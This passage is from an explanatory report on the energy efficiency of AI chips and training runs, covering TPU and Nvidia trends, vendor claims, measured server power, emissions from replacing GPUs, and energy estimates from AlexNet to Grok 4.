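Peak speed is efficiency times power, so a 29.3-fold rise in efficiency and a 123-fold rise in rated power over eight years made peak speed about 3,600 times higher. Each year, efficiency grew about 1.5 times (29.3^(1/8) = 1.53), rated power about 1.8 times (123^(1/8) = 1.82), and peak speed about 2.8 times. Jouppi and colleagues describe the growth in speed as "nearly 100%" a year, but doubling every year for eight years would give only a 256-fold rise.

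Google got more of the pod's extra speed from extra power than from better efficiency. The pod's rated power rose 123-fold because it had 36 times as many chips and each chip drew about 3.4 times as much power.

Progress was also uneven. TPU v5p came two years after TPU v4 and was only 6% more efficient, while Ironwood came two years after TPU v5p and was 5.6 times as efficient. Ironwood's new FP8 circuits account for a factor of two in that gain. In BF16, Ironwood is about 2.8 times as efficient as TPU v5p, and the gain since TPU v2 is 14.6-fold instead of 29.3-fold. A 14.6-fold gain over that period is 40% a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate for leading chips.

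Google has also published figures from chips in use, which show a smaller gain than the rated figures do. For every 10¹⁸ operations performed, it calculates emissions of 793 grams of carbon dioxide for TPU v4, 712 for TPU v5p and 195 for Ironwood. These figures count only emissions from electricity and ignore Google's purchases of clean energy. If emissions per kilowatt-hour are the same for all three chips, as they appear to be, the figures are proportional to the energy used per operation.

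On that measure Ironwood is 3.7 times as efficient as TPU v5p, compared with 5.6 times on rated power. The gain would be 2.8 times if all of Google's programs used BF16 and 5.6 times if they all used FP8, so Google may be running a mixture. Differences in utilisation could also explain part of the gap between the two measures. From TPU v4 to Ironwood, efficiency in use grew about 42% a year, compared with 56% on rated power.

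### Vendors' claims

Nvidia advertises much larger gains. One of its best-known claims is a thousandfold increase in AI computing over eight years, which the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues traced the two ends of the comparison. The P100 of 2016 did 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, and the top version of Blackwell does 20,000 trillion FP4 operations when it can skip zeros. The claim is about speed, but it is possible to turn it into a figure for efficiency:

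- Leaving out sparsity cuts the Blackwell figure to 10,000 trillion, and the gain to about 530 times.
- Using 16-bit arithmetic on both chips divides it by four, to about 130 times.
- Blackwell's 1,200 watts is four times the P100's 300, which leaves a gain of about 33 times in operations per watt.

A 33-fold gain in eight years is 55% a year, the same rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The gain still includes the effect of introducing Tensor Cores.

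Nvidia claims that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of Hopper, the H100's generation, and expects up to 10 times more from Rubin, according to Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics* (2026). Rated figures support only a small part of these gains. Even with the move to FP4, the B300 is 4.3 times as efficient as the H100, and Rubin's best gain over the B300 in any one format is about twofold.

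The rest of the claimed gain comes from measuring how many tokens a whole rack produces when it runs a trained model for many users, rather than how much arithmetic a chip does. *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Nvidia's figures for three large open models. Compared with Hopper, a rack of 72 B300-generation GPUs produces up to 10 times as many tokens per watt on Kimi K2.6, 20 times as many on GLM5.1 and 25 times as many on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The hardware is the same in all three comparisons, so each figure depends on the model and the system as well as the chip.

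Nvidia attributes these gains mostly to the links between GPUs. The models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. The parts sit on different GPUs, so every token causes traffic between chips. A Hopper server connects eight GPUs with NVLink and needs a slower network to reach any others, while the Blackwell rack connects all 72 with NVLink. This helps anyone who runs such models, but it does little for a researcher with four GPUs.

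The efficiency gain also depends on how fast each user receives tokens. A system that answers many users at once spreads its energy over more tokens, but each user waits longer. For example, at 20 tokens a second per user, an old server might produce 1,000 tokens per kilojoule and a new rack 4,000, a fourfold gain. At 100 tokens a second per user, the old server might have room for so few users that it produces only 100 tokens per kilojoule, while the new rack still produces 2,500, a 25-fold gain. Nvidia publishes curves that cover the whole range of speeds, but an "up to" figure gives the gain at only one speed.

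Software also affects energy efficiency. Nvidia says that better software raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month. Comparing a new rack running current software with an old server running last year's software would therefore overstate how much of the improvement came from hardware.

SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes an independent benchmark that runs the same tasks on chips from several manufacturers, including a long coding task with many steps. SemiAnalysis built it partly because companies often submit software written specially for a benchmark, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary performance. It reruns the tests on the H100, the B200 and other chips as public software improves.

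Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. This is evidence for Nvidia's argument that FLOP/s understates the performance of newer systems. But the figure covers all installed chips, old and new, and doesn't measure electricity, so it cannot confirm a gain of 10 or 50 times per watt.

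### Choosing a rate

| Question | Suitable yearly rate | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| How much will a laboratory save by buying new Nvidia chips if it keeps using 16-bit arithmetic? | 22–27% | 2.7–3.3× |
| How much have graphics and other programs that run on ordinary cores gained? | 26% | 3.2× |
| How much less power will a given amount of frontier training need, if formats keep getting shorter? | 40% | 5.4× |
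| How quickly did Nvidia's best chips improve between 2007 and 2025? | 55% | 9.1× |

A company that wants to know what a particular model will cost to run needs measurements of that model at the speed its users expect, rather than any of these rates.

Power forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides the growth in training compute, a factor of 4 to 5 a year, by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of training runs. It projects that the largest run of 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. Assuming efficiency gains of 22% a year for five years instead of 40% would about double the forecast power for the same run. The efficiency of whole AI supercomputers has improved by about 34% a year.

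Efficiency also affects how much electricity demand a given amount of spending creates. Epoch AI says that watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the prices of Nvidia's top chips rose 22.7% a year, much faster than their power draw, so watts per dollar fell by about 11% a year.

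The power that datacentre GPUs draw per dollar of purchase price fell between the P100 and the H100, but it may since have levelled off. A P100 cost $5,700 and drew 300 watts, or 53 watts per $1,000. An H100 at $34,000 draws about 21 watts per $1,000, and a B300, at a rough price of $50,000, draws 22. If watts per dollar stay flat, a company that doubles its spending on chips also doubles the power they draw, however efficient each chip becomes.

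### How long the trend can last

Gains from shorter number formats will run out first. The B300 does six times as many FP4 operations per second as BF16 operations, but a laboratory can get that speedup only once by switching formats. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further" below 4 bits, since a 2-bit number could take only four values. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any of the trends they report will continue at the same rate, because larger packages with several dies may also bring diminishing returns.

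AMD aims to raise the performance per watt of its AI racks 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, or about 65% a year, which is faster than every published trend for single chips. Like Nvidia's rack figures, this target can include gains from software, links and number formats. According to DataCenterNews, AMD's progress figure for 2026 combines measurements with modelled estimates where final performance data was missing.

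Physics sets a more distant limit on the efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this limit in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* by adding up the least energy an operation could need to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. For the smallest possible switching energy, they used Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature.

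The central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, or about 0.0002 pJ per operation. That is roughly 200 times as efficient as the chips of 2023, though the estimate is uncertain and the possible improvement ranges from 50 to 1,000 times. Each operation would still use some 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, because it has to switch many transistors and charge many wires.

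The table shows when chips would reach the limit if efficiency grew steadily from 2023.

| Yearly gain | If the room is 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2043 | 2050 | 2058 |
| 40% | 2035 | 2039 | 2044 |
| 55% | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |

The top row is the most realistic because the limit applies to operations in a fixed number format, while the faster rates include gains from using shorter formats. Even its dates may be too early. Based on its rated figures, the B300 does about 12 trillion FP4 operations per joule, and the central estimate of the limit is almost 400 times higher. The limit applies only to CMOS, so a different technology could exceed it.

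## Efficiency in real machines, and when replacing old cards pays

Rated efficiency is calculated from a chip's peak speed and rated power, and it leaves out the rest of the server. For an H100 in ordinary training, using the actual speed and power and including the server can triple the estimated energy per operation.

### What an H100 server draws

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) studies servers with eight H100s. Nvidia rates each server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), of which 5.6 kW is for the GPUs and the rest is for CPUs, memory, network equipment and fans. Some of the measurements came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the others came from power readings published by the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud for jobs on up to 64 servers.

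| Job | Servers | Average power per server | Share of rated power | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1 | 7.79 kW | 76% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| GPT-3 benchmark | 64 | 7.67 kW | 75% | 57 minutes | 465 kWh |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 70 billion parameters | 1 | 6.78 kW | 66% | 30 minutes | 3.4 kWh |
| The same | 8 | 7.73 kW | 76% | 5 minutes | 5.4 kWh |
| The same | 64 | 5.91 kW | 58% | 2 minutes | 12.1 kWh |
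| ResNet (images), 4,096 images per step | 1 | 5.76 kW | 56% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| ResNet (images), 512 images per step | 1 | 4.60 kW | 45% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |

No job averaged more than 76% of the server's rated power. Even a stress test that pushed the GPUs and CPUs to their limits at the same time drew 8.4 kW. An idle server drew 1.8 kW.

Many published estimates of training energy multiply GPU-hours by the chip's 700 watts, which leaves out the rest of the server. Others multiply server-hours by 10.2 kW, which assumes a load that no job reached. Newkirk and colleagues found average errors of 27% for the chip method and 37% for the server method, though one of their chart captions gives 22% and 42%. They then fitted a curve that starts at idle power and levels off as the arithmetic per training step grows, with separate limits for language models and image networks. Its average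 error was about 11%, and about 5% on four jobs not used to fit it.

The busiest server drew 7.79 kW, or 974 watts per GPU, so even at peak speed an H100 would use 0.98 pJ per FP16 operation rather than the rated 0.7 pJ. At half of peak speed, it would use about 2 pJ. Cooling and electrical losses that add 10% bring this to about 2.2 pJ, three times the rated figure. A server at half speed may draw somewhat less power than the busiest one, so the true figure could be a little lower.

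Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 H100s would use 49 million kWh. Using the server's rated power instead would give 68 million. They had no data from clusters of that size, where chips may wait for each other more often.

### Chips that wait

The two ResNet jobs in the table show how much energy underused GPUs can waste. With 512 images per step, average GPU utilisation was only 36%, compared with 77–93% in the other Brookhaven jobs. Newkirk and colleagues think the small batches caused frequent memory transfers, which held up the GPUs. The server still drew 80% as much power as with the larger batches but took five times as long, so it used four times the energy.

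These utilisation percentages are probably the share of time a GPU was doing any work, which is what monitoring software normally reports. A GPU can reach 100% by that measure and still run far below its peak speed.

GPUs that share a language model also wait for each other. One that finishes its part early draws less power until the others catch up. The whole cluster pauses when its servers exchange updates or save their work. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the power draw of a cluster with 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds.

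Chips waste more energy waiting as a job spreads over more of them. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) compared results for fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on clusters of different sizes. With 64 times as many accelerators, the job took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. Energy use would have stayed the same if the work had divided perfectly. GPU-hours rose about 4.5-fold (64 × 0.07), because the chips spent a larger share of their time communicating. Energy rose a little less, because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one.

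This job was unusually short, and 64 servers were far more than it needed. The GPT-3 benchmark, a much larger job, kept 64 servers at almost the same average power as the busiest single server. A researcher with a small job can therefore save energy by using fewer GPUs and waiting longer for the result.

In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that TPU v5p chips across Google's whole fleet used 1.65 kWh for every 10¹⁸ operations, or 5.9 pJ per operation, including the host computer and cooling. Their emissions data imply that each v5p, with its share of that equipment, drew about 600 watts on average. The average chip was therefore doing about 100 trillion operations per second, or 22% of its peak speed in BF16. The same calculation gives 17% for TPU v4. Both percentages include idle time and work other than training, and they are not far below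 the average of 27% inferred for the training runs of notable models.

Google also measured how much power the rest of the server uses. The host computer took about 39% of the electricity in a TPU v5p machine and 55% in a v5e machine, which holds eight smaller chips. An idle machine still draws about 60% of its average power.

### Benchmarks that measure the whole system

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks run by MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. Its power benchmark requires companies to measure the electricity the whole system uses while it runs a standard task. Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 results from 60 systems, from tiny sensors to datacentre clusters.

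Only 12 of those results were for training. Attaching a meter to every server in a large cluster is impractical, so companies use their machines' built-in sensors and may estimate the power of the network switches. The benchmark also leaves out the building's cooling. It counts the fans in an air-cooled server but not the external pumps of a liquid-cooled one, so liquid cooling can look more efficient than it is.

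There are many more results for running finished models, and they show how much software can improve a machine's efficiency after purchase. Tschand and colleagues compared datacentre systems that companies had entered in consecutive benchmark rounds with identical hardware. Energy efficiency improved in 89% of the comparisons, and by more than 50% in 18% of them. Ordinary users may gain less, because companies tune their software for these benchmarks.

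The same data show how shorter number formats affect efficiency. One version of the BERT task requires a system to keep 99% of the original model's accuracy, and a harder version requires 99.9%. Companies could meet the easier target with 8-bit integers but needed FP16 for the harder one, which halved energy efficiency. After new chips added FP8, systems on the harder task reached about 85% of the efficiency of those on the easier one. FP8 therefore saved a lot of energy on complete machines, although these results are for running a model, not training one.

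### Eight cards in one metered server

Neither of these studies tested the gaming or workstation cards that many universities use. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) did, in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*. They trained a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network built like a language model, on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while a wattmeter recorded the entire server's electricity use every second. For each setup, they skipped the first ten minutes and averaged at least fifteen minutes of steady running. They measured efficiency in images processed per joule.

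The eight cards came out between 2015 and 2023 and belong to five Nvidia generations:

- Maxwell: GTX Titan X
- Pascal: Titan X, Quadro P5000 and GTX 1080 Ti
- Turing: RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 2070 SUPER
- Ampere: RTX A6000
- Ada Lovelace: RTX 5000 Ada

The Turing cards were about five times as efficient as the Pascal cards, and the Ampere and Ada cards were about twice as efficient as the Turing cards. Part of the gain came from software that only the newer cards can use. Pascal cards have no Tensor Cores and ran about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so they did the job in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). They also could not use the compiler in PyTorch, the most widely used software library for training neural networks. Turing cards supported 16-bit arithmetic and the compiler but not Flash attention, a way of computing the attention step with fewer memory reads. Ampere and Ada cards supported all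 three.

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured how much different software optimizations improved efficiency on the RTX A6000. Compiling the model into code tailored to the GPU improved it by about 8%, TF32 arithmetic by 63%, and mixed precision, which does most of the matrix multiplications in 16 bits, by 188%. Together, mixed precision, compilation and Flash attention made training about four times as efficient as it was on the same card without them. These figures are based on the number of images processed, not how well the model learned from them, and mixed precision may change how much training a model needs.

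Software updates also improved efficiency, but not always. With mixed precision on, efficiency rose 27% between PyTorch 1.7 in late 2020 and version 1.13 about two years later. Version 2.0 lowered it by 25%, and version 2.1 raised it to 43% above version 1.13. Version 2.2 added another 9%, and efficiency has changed little since. Until version 1.12, PyTorch used TF32 by default, which made training about 85% more efficient than FP32. The developers then turned TF32 off by default to favour numerical accuracy, so a researcher who updated without changing any settings would have used much more electricity for the same work.

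Most other upgrades made little difference. Seven CPU models released between 2014 and 2020 gave similar results, though one was 8% more efficient than the usual CPU. Adding memory to the server did not help once it had enough to run the job, and a second A6000 improved efficiency by at most 4%. Cutting the speed of the PCIe connection to a quarter lowered efficiency by only 3%.

Storage mattered more. Reading the photographs from a hard disk instead of a solid-state drive made the server 65% less efficient, because the GPU had to wait for data. A free file format that stores images in the order the program reads them removed almost all of the loss without a new drive.

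### Power limits

A power limit, or power cap, stops a GPU from drawing more than a chosen number of watts. The GPU stays under the limit by lowering its clock speed and voltage, so each operation uses less energy but the job takes longer. The rest of the server draws power for that extra time, so a limit that is too low wastes energy. López-Rauhut and colleagues looked for the best setting by lowering each card's limit in steps of 20 watts.

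The best power limit improved the efficiency of the A6000 and the RTX 5000 Ada by only 4–5%, but it helped the Pascal and Turing cards more. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite another group that found a gain of up to 45% for an H100 training a Vision Transformer, although the two groups measured power differently. The H100 has a much higher power limit than the workstation cards (700 watts against 250 or 300), so lowering it probably improves efficiency more. A researcher who pays for electricity or works with a fixed power supply can test lower limits in an afternoon without buying anything.

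### Six years of choices in Germany

The emissions from making a new card are part of its embodied impact, which covers mining, manufacturing, transport and disposal. Replacing an old card reduces total emissions only if the new card's lower electricity use avoids more emissions than its production caused.

López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated emissions for a laboratory that bought a server with one RTX 2080 Ti in 2019 and ran it from January 2021 to December 2026. The laboratory could keep the card, replace it with an A6000 in 2021, or make that replacement and then switch to an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024. Unless a scenario specified otherwise, the laboratory updated PyTorch whenever a new version was more efficient, used the best power limits and turned the server off when there was no work.

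The table gives total emissions in kilograms of CO₂ equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The number of images per day stays constant. At the start, this workload keeps the RTX 2080 Ti busy either 30% or 90% of the time. Better software and newer cards then finish it sooner.

| Choice in Germany | 30% use at the start | 90% use at the start |
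|---|---|---|
| Keep the RTX 2080 Ti | 1,956 | 3,872 |
| Replace the card once | 1,958 (no change) | 3,373 (−13%) |
| Replace the card twice | 2,146 (+10%) | 3,482 (−10%) |
| Replace the card and the whole server twice | 4,506 (+130%) | 5,842 (+51%) |
| Keep the card and never update PyTorch | 2,409 (+23%) | 5,232 (+35%) |
| Keep the card and never turn the server off | 3,213 (+64%) | 4,490 (+16%) |

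Making the A6000 produces 253 kg of emissions. In the busy laboratory, the new card saved 752 kg of emissions from electricity over six years, three times its production emissions. In the less busy laboratory it saved 251 kg, almost exactly its production emissions. With this server and Germany's electricity, one upgrade therefore breaks even on emissions at about 30% use.

The A6000 reduced electricity emissions by only 26%, much less than a twofold gain in efficiency would suggest. This is probably partly because Flash attention, one source of the A6000's advantage, arrived in PyTorch only in 2023.

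The second upgrade looks worse partly because of how its production emissions are counted. López-Rauhut and colleagues assign all 227 kg of emissions from making the RTX 5000 Ada to the three years before January 2027, as if the laboratory would then stop using it. If the card lasted six years and half of those emissions fell outside the study, two upgrades would produce about 3,370 kg in the busy laboratory, the same as one upgrade.

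In the less busy laboratory, turning off the server when it was idle cut emissions more than either upgrade did. The server drew 80 watts when idle and 0.2 watts when off. Leaving it on added 1,257 kg of emissions over the six years, about five times the emissions from making an A6000.

López-Rauhut and colleagues also tried a workload that doubled every three years. When use started low, one upgrade cut total emissions by 9% and two upgrades cut them by 5%. When use started high, the RTX 2080 Ti could not keep up, so the laboratory had to replace it. A second replacement then saved only 2%.

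### Sweden, Poland and a fuller schedule

The same choices give different results where electricity is cleaner or dirtier than in Germany. The table gives total emissions in kilograms for a laboratory whose GPU is initially busy 90% of the time. In the lower half, the laboratory adds work after each hardware or software improvement until the GPU is back at 90%.

| | South-central Sweden | Germany | Poland |
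|---|---|---|---|
| **Same work every day** | | | |
| Keep the card | 1,161 | 3,872 | 6,480 |
| Replace it once | 1,370 (+18%) | 3,373 (−13%) | 5,286 (−18%) |
| Replace it twice | 1,589 (+37%) | 3,482 (−10%) | 5,284 (−18%) |
| **GPU always 90% busy** | | | |
| Keep the card | 1,243 | 5,261 | 9,126 |
| Replace it once | 1,660 (+34%) | 8,301 (+58%) | 14,682 (+61%) |
| Replace it twice | 1,863 (+50%) | 8,149 (+55%) | 14,172 (+55%) |

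In Sweden, the server's electricity caused 167 kg of emissions over six years with an unchanged workload. Making an A6000 causes 253 kg, so even a card that used no electricity could not have offset its manufacturing emissions in that time.

In Germany and Poland, filling each new card to 90% of its capacity added more emissions than the cards' efficiency saved. A laboratory in Germany that upgraded twice and filled its cards this way emitted 4,667 kg more than one that bought the same cards and kept its work constant, and in Poland the difference was 8,888 kg. This is a form of rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper.

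In the German case with one upgrade, filling the card with work more than tripled the electricity emissions, from 2,126 to 7,054 kg, but the laboratory also did more research. Since the card and software were the same in both cases, it must have processed at least three times as many images. Whether that was worth the extra emissions depends on the value of the additional experiments, which these calculations leave out.

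Other environmental impacts favour keeping old cards. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that making the hardware uses at least a thousand times as much water as supplying the server's electricity, after adjusting for local scarcity. One upgrade raised embodied water use by 21% and the depletion of minerals and metals by 10%, while two upgrades raised them by 38% and 19%. No electricity saving can offset the added depletion. They intended their production figures only as rough orders of magnitude, and they tested one type of job on one server, so the break-even points would differ for other work.

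### Google's life-cycle figures

Google has estimated the emissions of its TPUs from the mining of raw materials to disposal. Google's measure, compute carbon intensity, is the grams of CO₂ equivalent emitted for every 10¹⁸ operations the chips perform in use. It includes emissions from manufacturing the chip and its host computer, a share of the building's emissions, and those from six years of electricity. It leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage machines.

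Schneider and colleagues estimate the embodied emissions of one TPU v5p at 1,101 kg. The chip accounts for 585 kg, its share of the host computer for 299 kg and its share of the building for 218 kg. Six years of electricity adds 11,532 kg at the average emissions rate of the grids that supply Google. If Google takes credit for the clean energy it buys, this falls to 4,288 kg, the figure it uses in its headline results.

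With that credit, TPU v5p's total in January 2026 was 265 grams per 10¹⁸ operations, according to Jouppi and colleagues. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) puts Ironwood's total about 3.7 times lower, at roughly 72 grams. Electricity emissions and embodied emissions per operation each fell by about that factor. Making an Ironwood chip causes more emissions than making a v5p, but the chip spreads them over many more operations. All of these figures come from Google, which rents out the chips.

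Google's figures also show how much emissions depend on keeping chips busy. Between October 2024 and January 2026, total emissions per operation for TPU v5e fell by 43%, from 398 to 228 grams, although the chip had not changed. Huang and Patterson attribute the fall to a 72% rise in average utilisation.

The measure counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one, a weakness that Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Switching to FP8 therefore lowers emissions per operation even if it makes the finished model need more operations.

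Multiplying these figures by the number of operations in a training run gives a rough estimate for that run. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which would produce about 83 million grams, or 83 tonnes, on TPU v5p. Jouppi and colleagues give the result as 83 million metric tons, which is a million times too high. Schneider and colleagues did the same calculation with the earlier measurements and correctly got 107 tonnes for TPU v4 and 89 for TPU v5p.

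### Why a datacentre and a laboratory can reach different answers

The emissions from making an old card have already happened, so they should not affect the decision to replace it. The table compares the emissions from making the new hardware with the electricity emissions it saves for the same amount of work, for the upgrade from TPU v5p to Ironwood and for López-Rauhut and colleagues' first upgrade. The Google figures are in grams per 10¹⁸ operations, and the laboratory figures are in kilograms over six years. Embodied emissions make up about 8% of Ironwood's total on the average grid, or about 17 grams per 10¹⁸ operations.

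| Replacement | Making the new hardware | Electricity emissions saved | Production as a share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, average grid emissions | 17 g | 517 g | 3% |
| Google, with credit for clean energy | 17 g | about 145 g | 12% |
| Laboratory in Poland, 90% use | 253 kg | 1,447 kg | 17% |
| Laboratory in Germany, 90% use | 253 kg | 752 kg | 34% |
| Laboratory in Germany, 30% use | 253 kg | 251 kg | 101% |
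| Laboratory in Sweden, 90% use | 253 kg | 44 kg | 575% |

A share below 100% means that the replacement lowers total emissions, and Google's upgrade is well below that. Ironwood cuts electricity emissions per operation by 73%, compared with 26% for the laboratory's new card. Google can also keep each chip busy by sharing it among many users, while the laboratory's GPU sits idle whenever its few users have no jobs to run. Both results can be right, because the same rule gives different answers for different machines. However, Google's result depends on the new chips lasting six years at the utilisation it measured.

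For larger computing centres, *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing equipment more than four years old could cut its projected emissions by at least 75% in many countries where electricity has medium to high emissions. *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) compared upgrades between servers with P100, V100 and A100 chips and found that the time an upgrade takes to offset its production emissions depends heavily on the energy source.

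When electricity is cleaner, operators minimise total emissions by keeping chips longer. *ReGate* (2025) modelled chips similar to TPUs running the largest Llama 3.1 model, on electricity with about a sixth of the average emissions of Google's grids. Total emissions were lowest when the operator replaced the chips every four years. *CarbonSim* (2026) found that older machines can remain competitive at low to moderate use, especially where electricity is clean. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) predicts that, as grids become cleaner, most scientific computing centres will eventually cause more emissions by buying hardware than by running it.

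A laboratory can sometimes avoid production emissions by buying a used card. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running large models on discarded datacentre GPUs, counts only the electricity for such cards because reusing them requires no new manufacturing. A laboratory with a server that can power and cool a retired A100 could get mixed precision and Flash attention this way.

Upgrading cuts a datacentre's emissions only if the new chips take over the old ones' work and the operator turns the old ones off. An operator that keeps its TPU v5ps and adds Ironwoods gets more computing power, but its total emissions go up. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues found that hardware improvements lagged behind growth in demand in 72% of the cases they studied.

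## Energy per training run: has efficiency kept up with scale?

The number of operations in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year since GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The energy per operation has fallen by only about 30% a year, so the energy the largest runs use has roughly tripled every year. Efficiency has improved much faster when measured by the energy needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability.

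### The energy identity

Four numbers determine the energy of a training run:

energy = operations ÷ (peak efficiency × utilisation) × overheads

Dividing a training run's operations by the chip's peak efficiency (its rated operations per joule) and by utilisation gives the energy the chips would use at their rated power. The overheads then correct for the chips actually drawing less than that, and add the electricity used by the rest of the computer system and the building.

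For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, chips that can do a trillion operations per joule would use 10¹³ joules at peak speed, or 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh; one GWh is a million kWh). At one-third utilisation they would use 8.3 GWh, and multiplying by 1.5 for overheads brings the total to 12.5 GWh.

### Four runs, from AlexNet to Grok 4

**AlexNet (2012)** went through 1.2 million training images about 90 times. Each image took about 0.7 billion multiply-add pairs in the forward pass, or 1.4 billion operations, and training tripled that, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two GTX 580 cards were each rated at 244 watts and ran for five to six days. Nobody published a meter reading, so the calculation below assumes that the rest of the computer used half as much power as the cards.

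Training **GPT-3 (2020)** took about two weeks on 10,000 V100s. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ operations for the run and a peak power draw of 4.8 megawatts, including the servers and the building. Average draw during training is typically about three-quarters of the peak, so the run used about 1.2 GWh.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took 57 million A100-hours, equivalent to 25,000 chips running for 95 days, and used 32.8 GWh. Epoch AI puts peak power at 19 megawatts, and running at three-quarters of that for 95 days would use 32.5 GWh. The close agreement is weak confirmation, because both estimates depend on the same reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on how many chips.

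Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 (2025) took 246 million H100-hours and about 310 GWh. The energy estimate assumes 700 watts per GPU, multiplied by 2.03 for the other computing hardware, 1.2 for the building's overhead and 0.75 for average draw.

| | AlexNet | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip | GTX 580 | V100 | A100 | H100 |
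| Chip-hours | 264 | 3.4 million | 57 million | 246 million |
| Peak efficiency (billion operations per joule) | 6.5 | 417 | 780 | 1,413 |
| Implied utilisation | 31% | 21% | 33% | 57% |
| Overheads | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.8 |
| Energy | 97 kWh | 1.2 GWh | 32.8 GWh | 310 GWh |
| Energy per useful operation | 740 pJ | 14 pJ | 5.6 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

Training AlexNet used about as much electricity as an average American home uses in three days. Training Grok 4 used as much as 29,000 such homes use in a year. Energy per useful operation fell about 330-fold between the two runs, but the number of operations rose about a billionfold, so total energy rose about three million times.

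Without those gains in efficiency, training Grok 4 would have been impractical. At AlexNet's 740 pJ per operation, it would have needed about 100,000 GWh, more than half of the 176,000 GWh that all American datacentres used in 2023. Training GPT-3 again at Grok 4's energy per operation would take about 0.2 GWh, a sixth of what the original run used.

The Grok 4 column is the least certain. Epoch AI based it largely on vague public statements by xAI, the model's developer, and the implied utilisation of 57% is high for a run of this size. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, gives 30–40% as typical. If xAI reached only 35%, the same number of operations would have taken about 500 GWh.

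### What is known about runs in 2026

Developers have disclosed little about the energy used to train their 2026 models. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's records, in *Frontier training power draw*, runs to August 2026 and puts the highest power draw at just over 100 megawatts, about 20 times GPT-3's. Grok 3 had already reached 110 megawatts in February 2025. The record has probably stayed flat more because of secrecy than because growth paused, since companies have kept building larger clusters. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that xAI's second Memphis datacentre, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which would put it well ahead of Amazon's site in Indiana.

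The identity gives a rough estimate of how much energy a 2026 run could use. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A run one year further along that trend than Grok 4 would need 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. On B300s, with the same utilisation and overheads as Grok 4, it would use about 1,070 GWh in BF16 or 535 GWh in FP8. Even with the newer chip and FP8, the run would use 1.7 times as much energy as Grok 4.

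### Why power has grown more slowly than compute

Epoch AI has estimated the power draw of 211 notable models. Among frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release, power draw has grown by a factor of about 2.1 a year since 2010. The rate is similar for the top five models (2.2) and the top twenty (2.1). Nearly all of the growth came from using more chips, since the power draw of each chip rose by only a few percent a year.

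Training compute grew about four times a year, roughly twice as fast as power. Epoch AI explains the gap with three changes over the past ten years:

- Hardware became 12 times as efficient.
- Shorter number formats gave another factor of 8.
- Training runs became about 4 times as long.

These factors multiply to 384, equivalent to growth of 1.81 times a year over ten years. Dividing the fourfold annual growth in compute by 1.81 gives power growth of 2.2 times a year, close to the measured rate.

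Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 should improve efficiency by a factor of about 4, but the factor for number formats is larger. The extra gain probably comes from the one-time move to Tensor Cores, which made the V100 eight times as efficient in FP16 as its ordinary cores were in FP32.

### Longer runs save power but not energy

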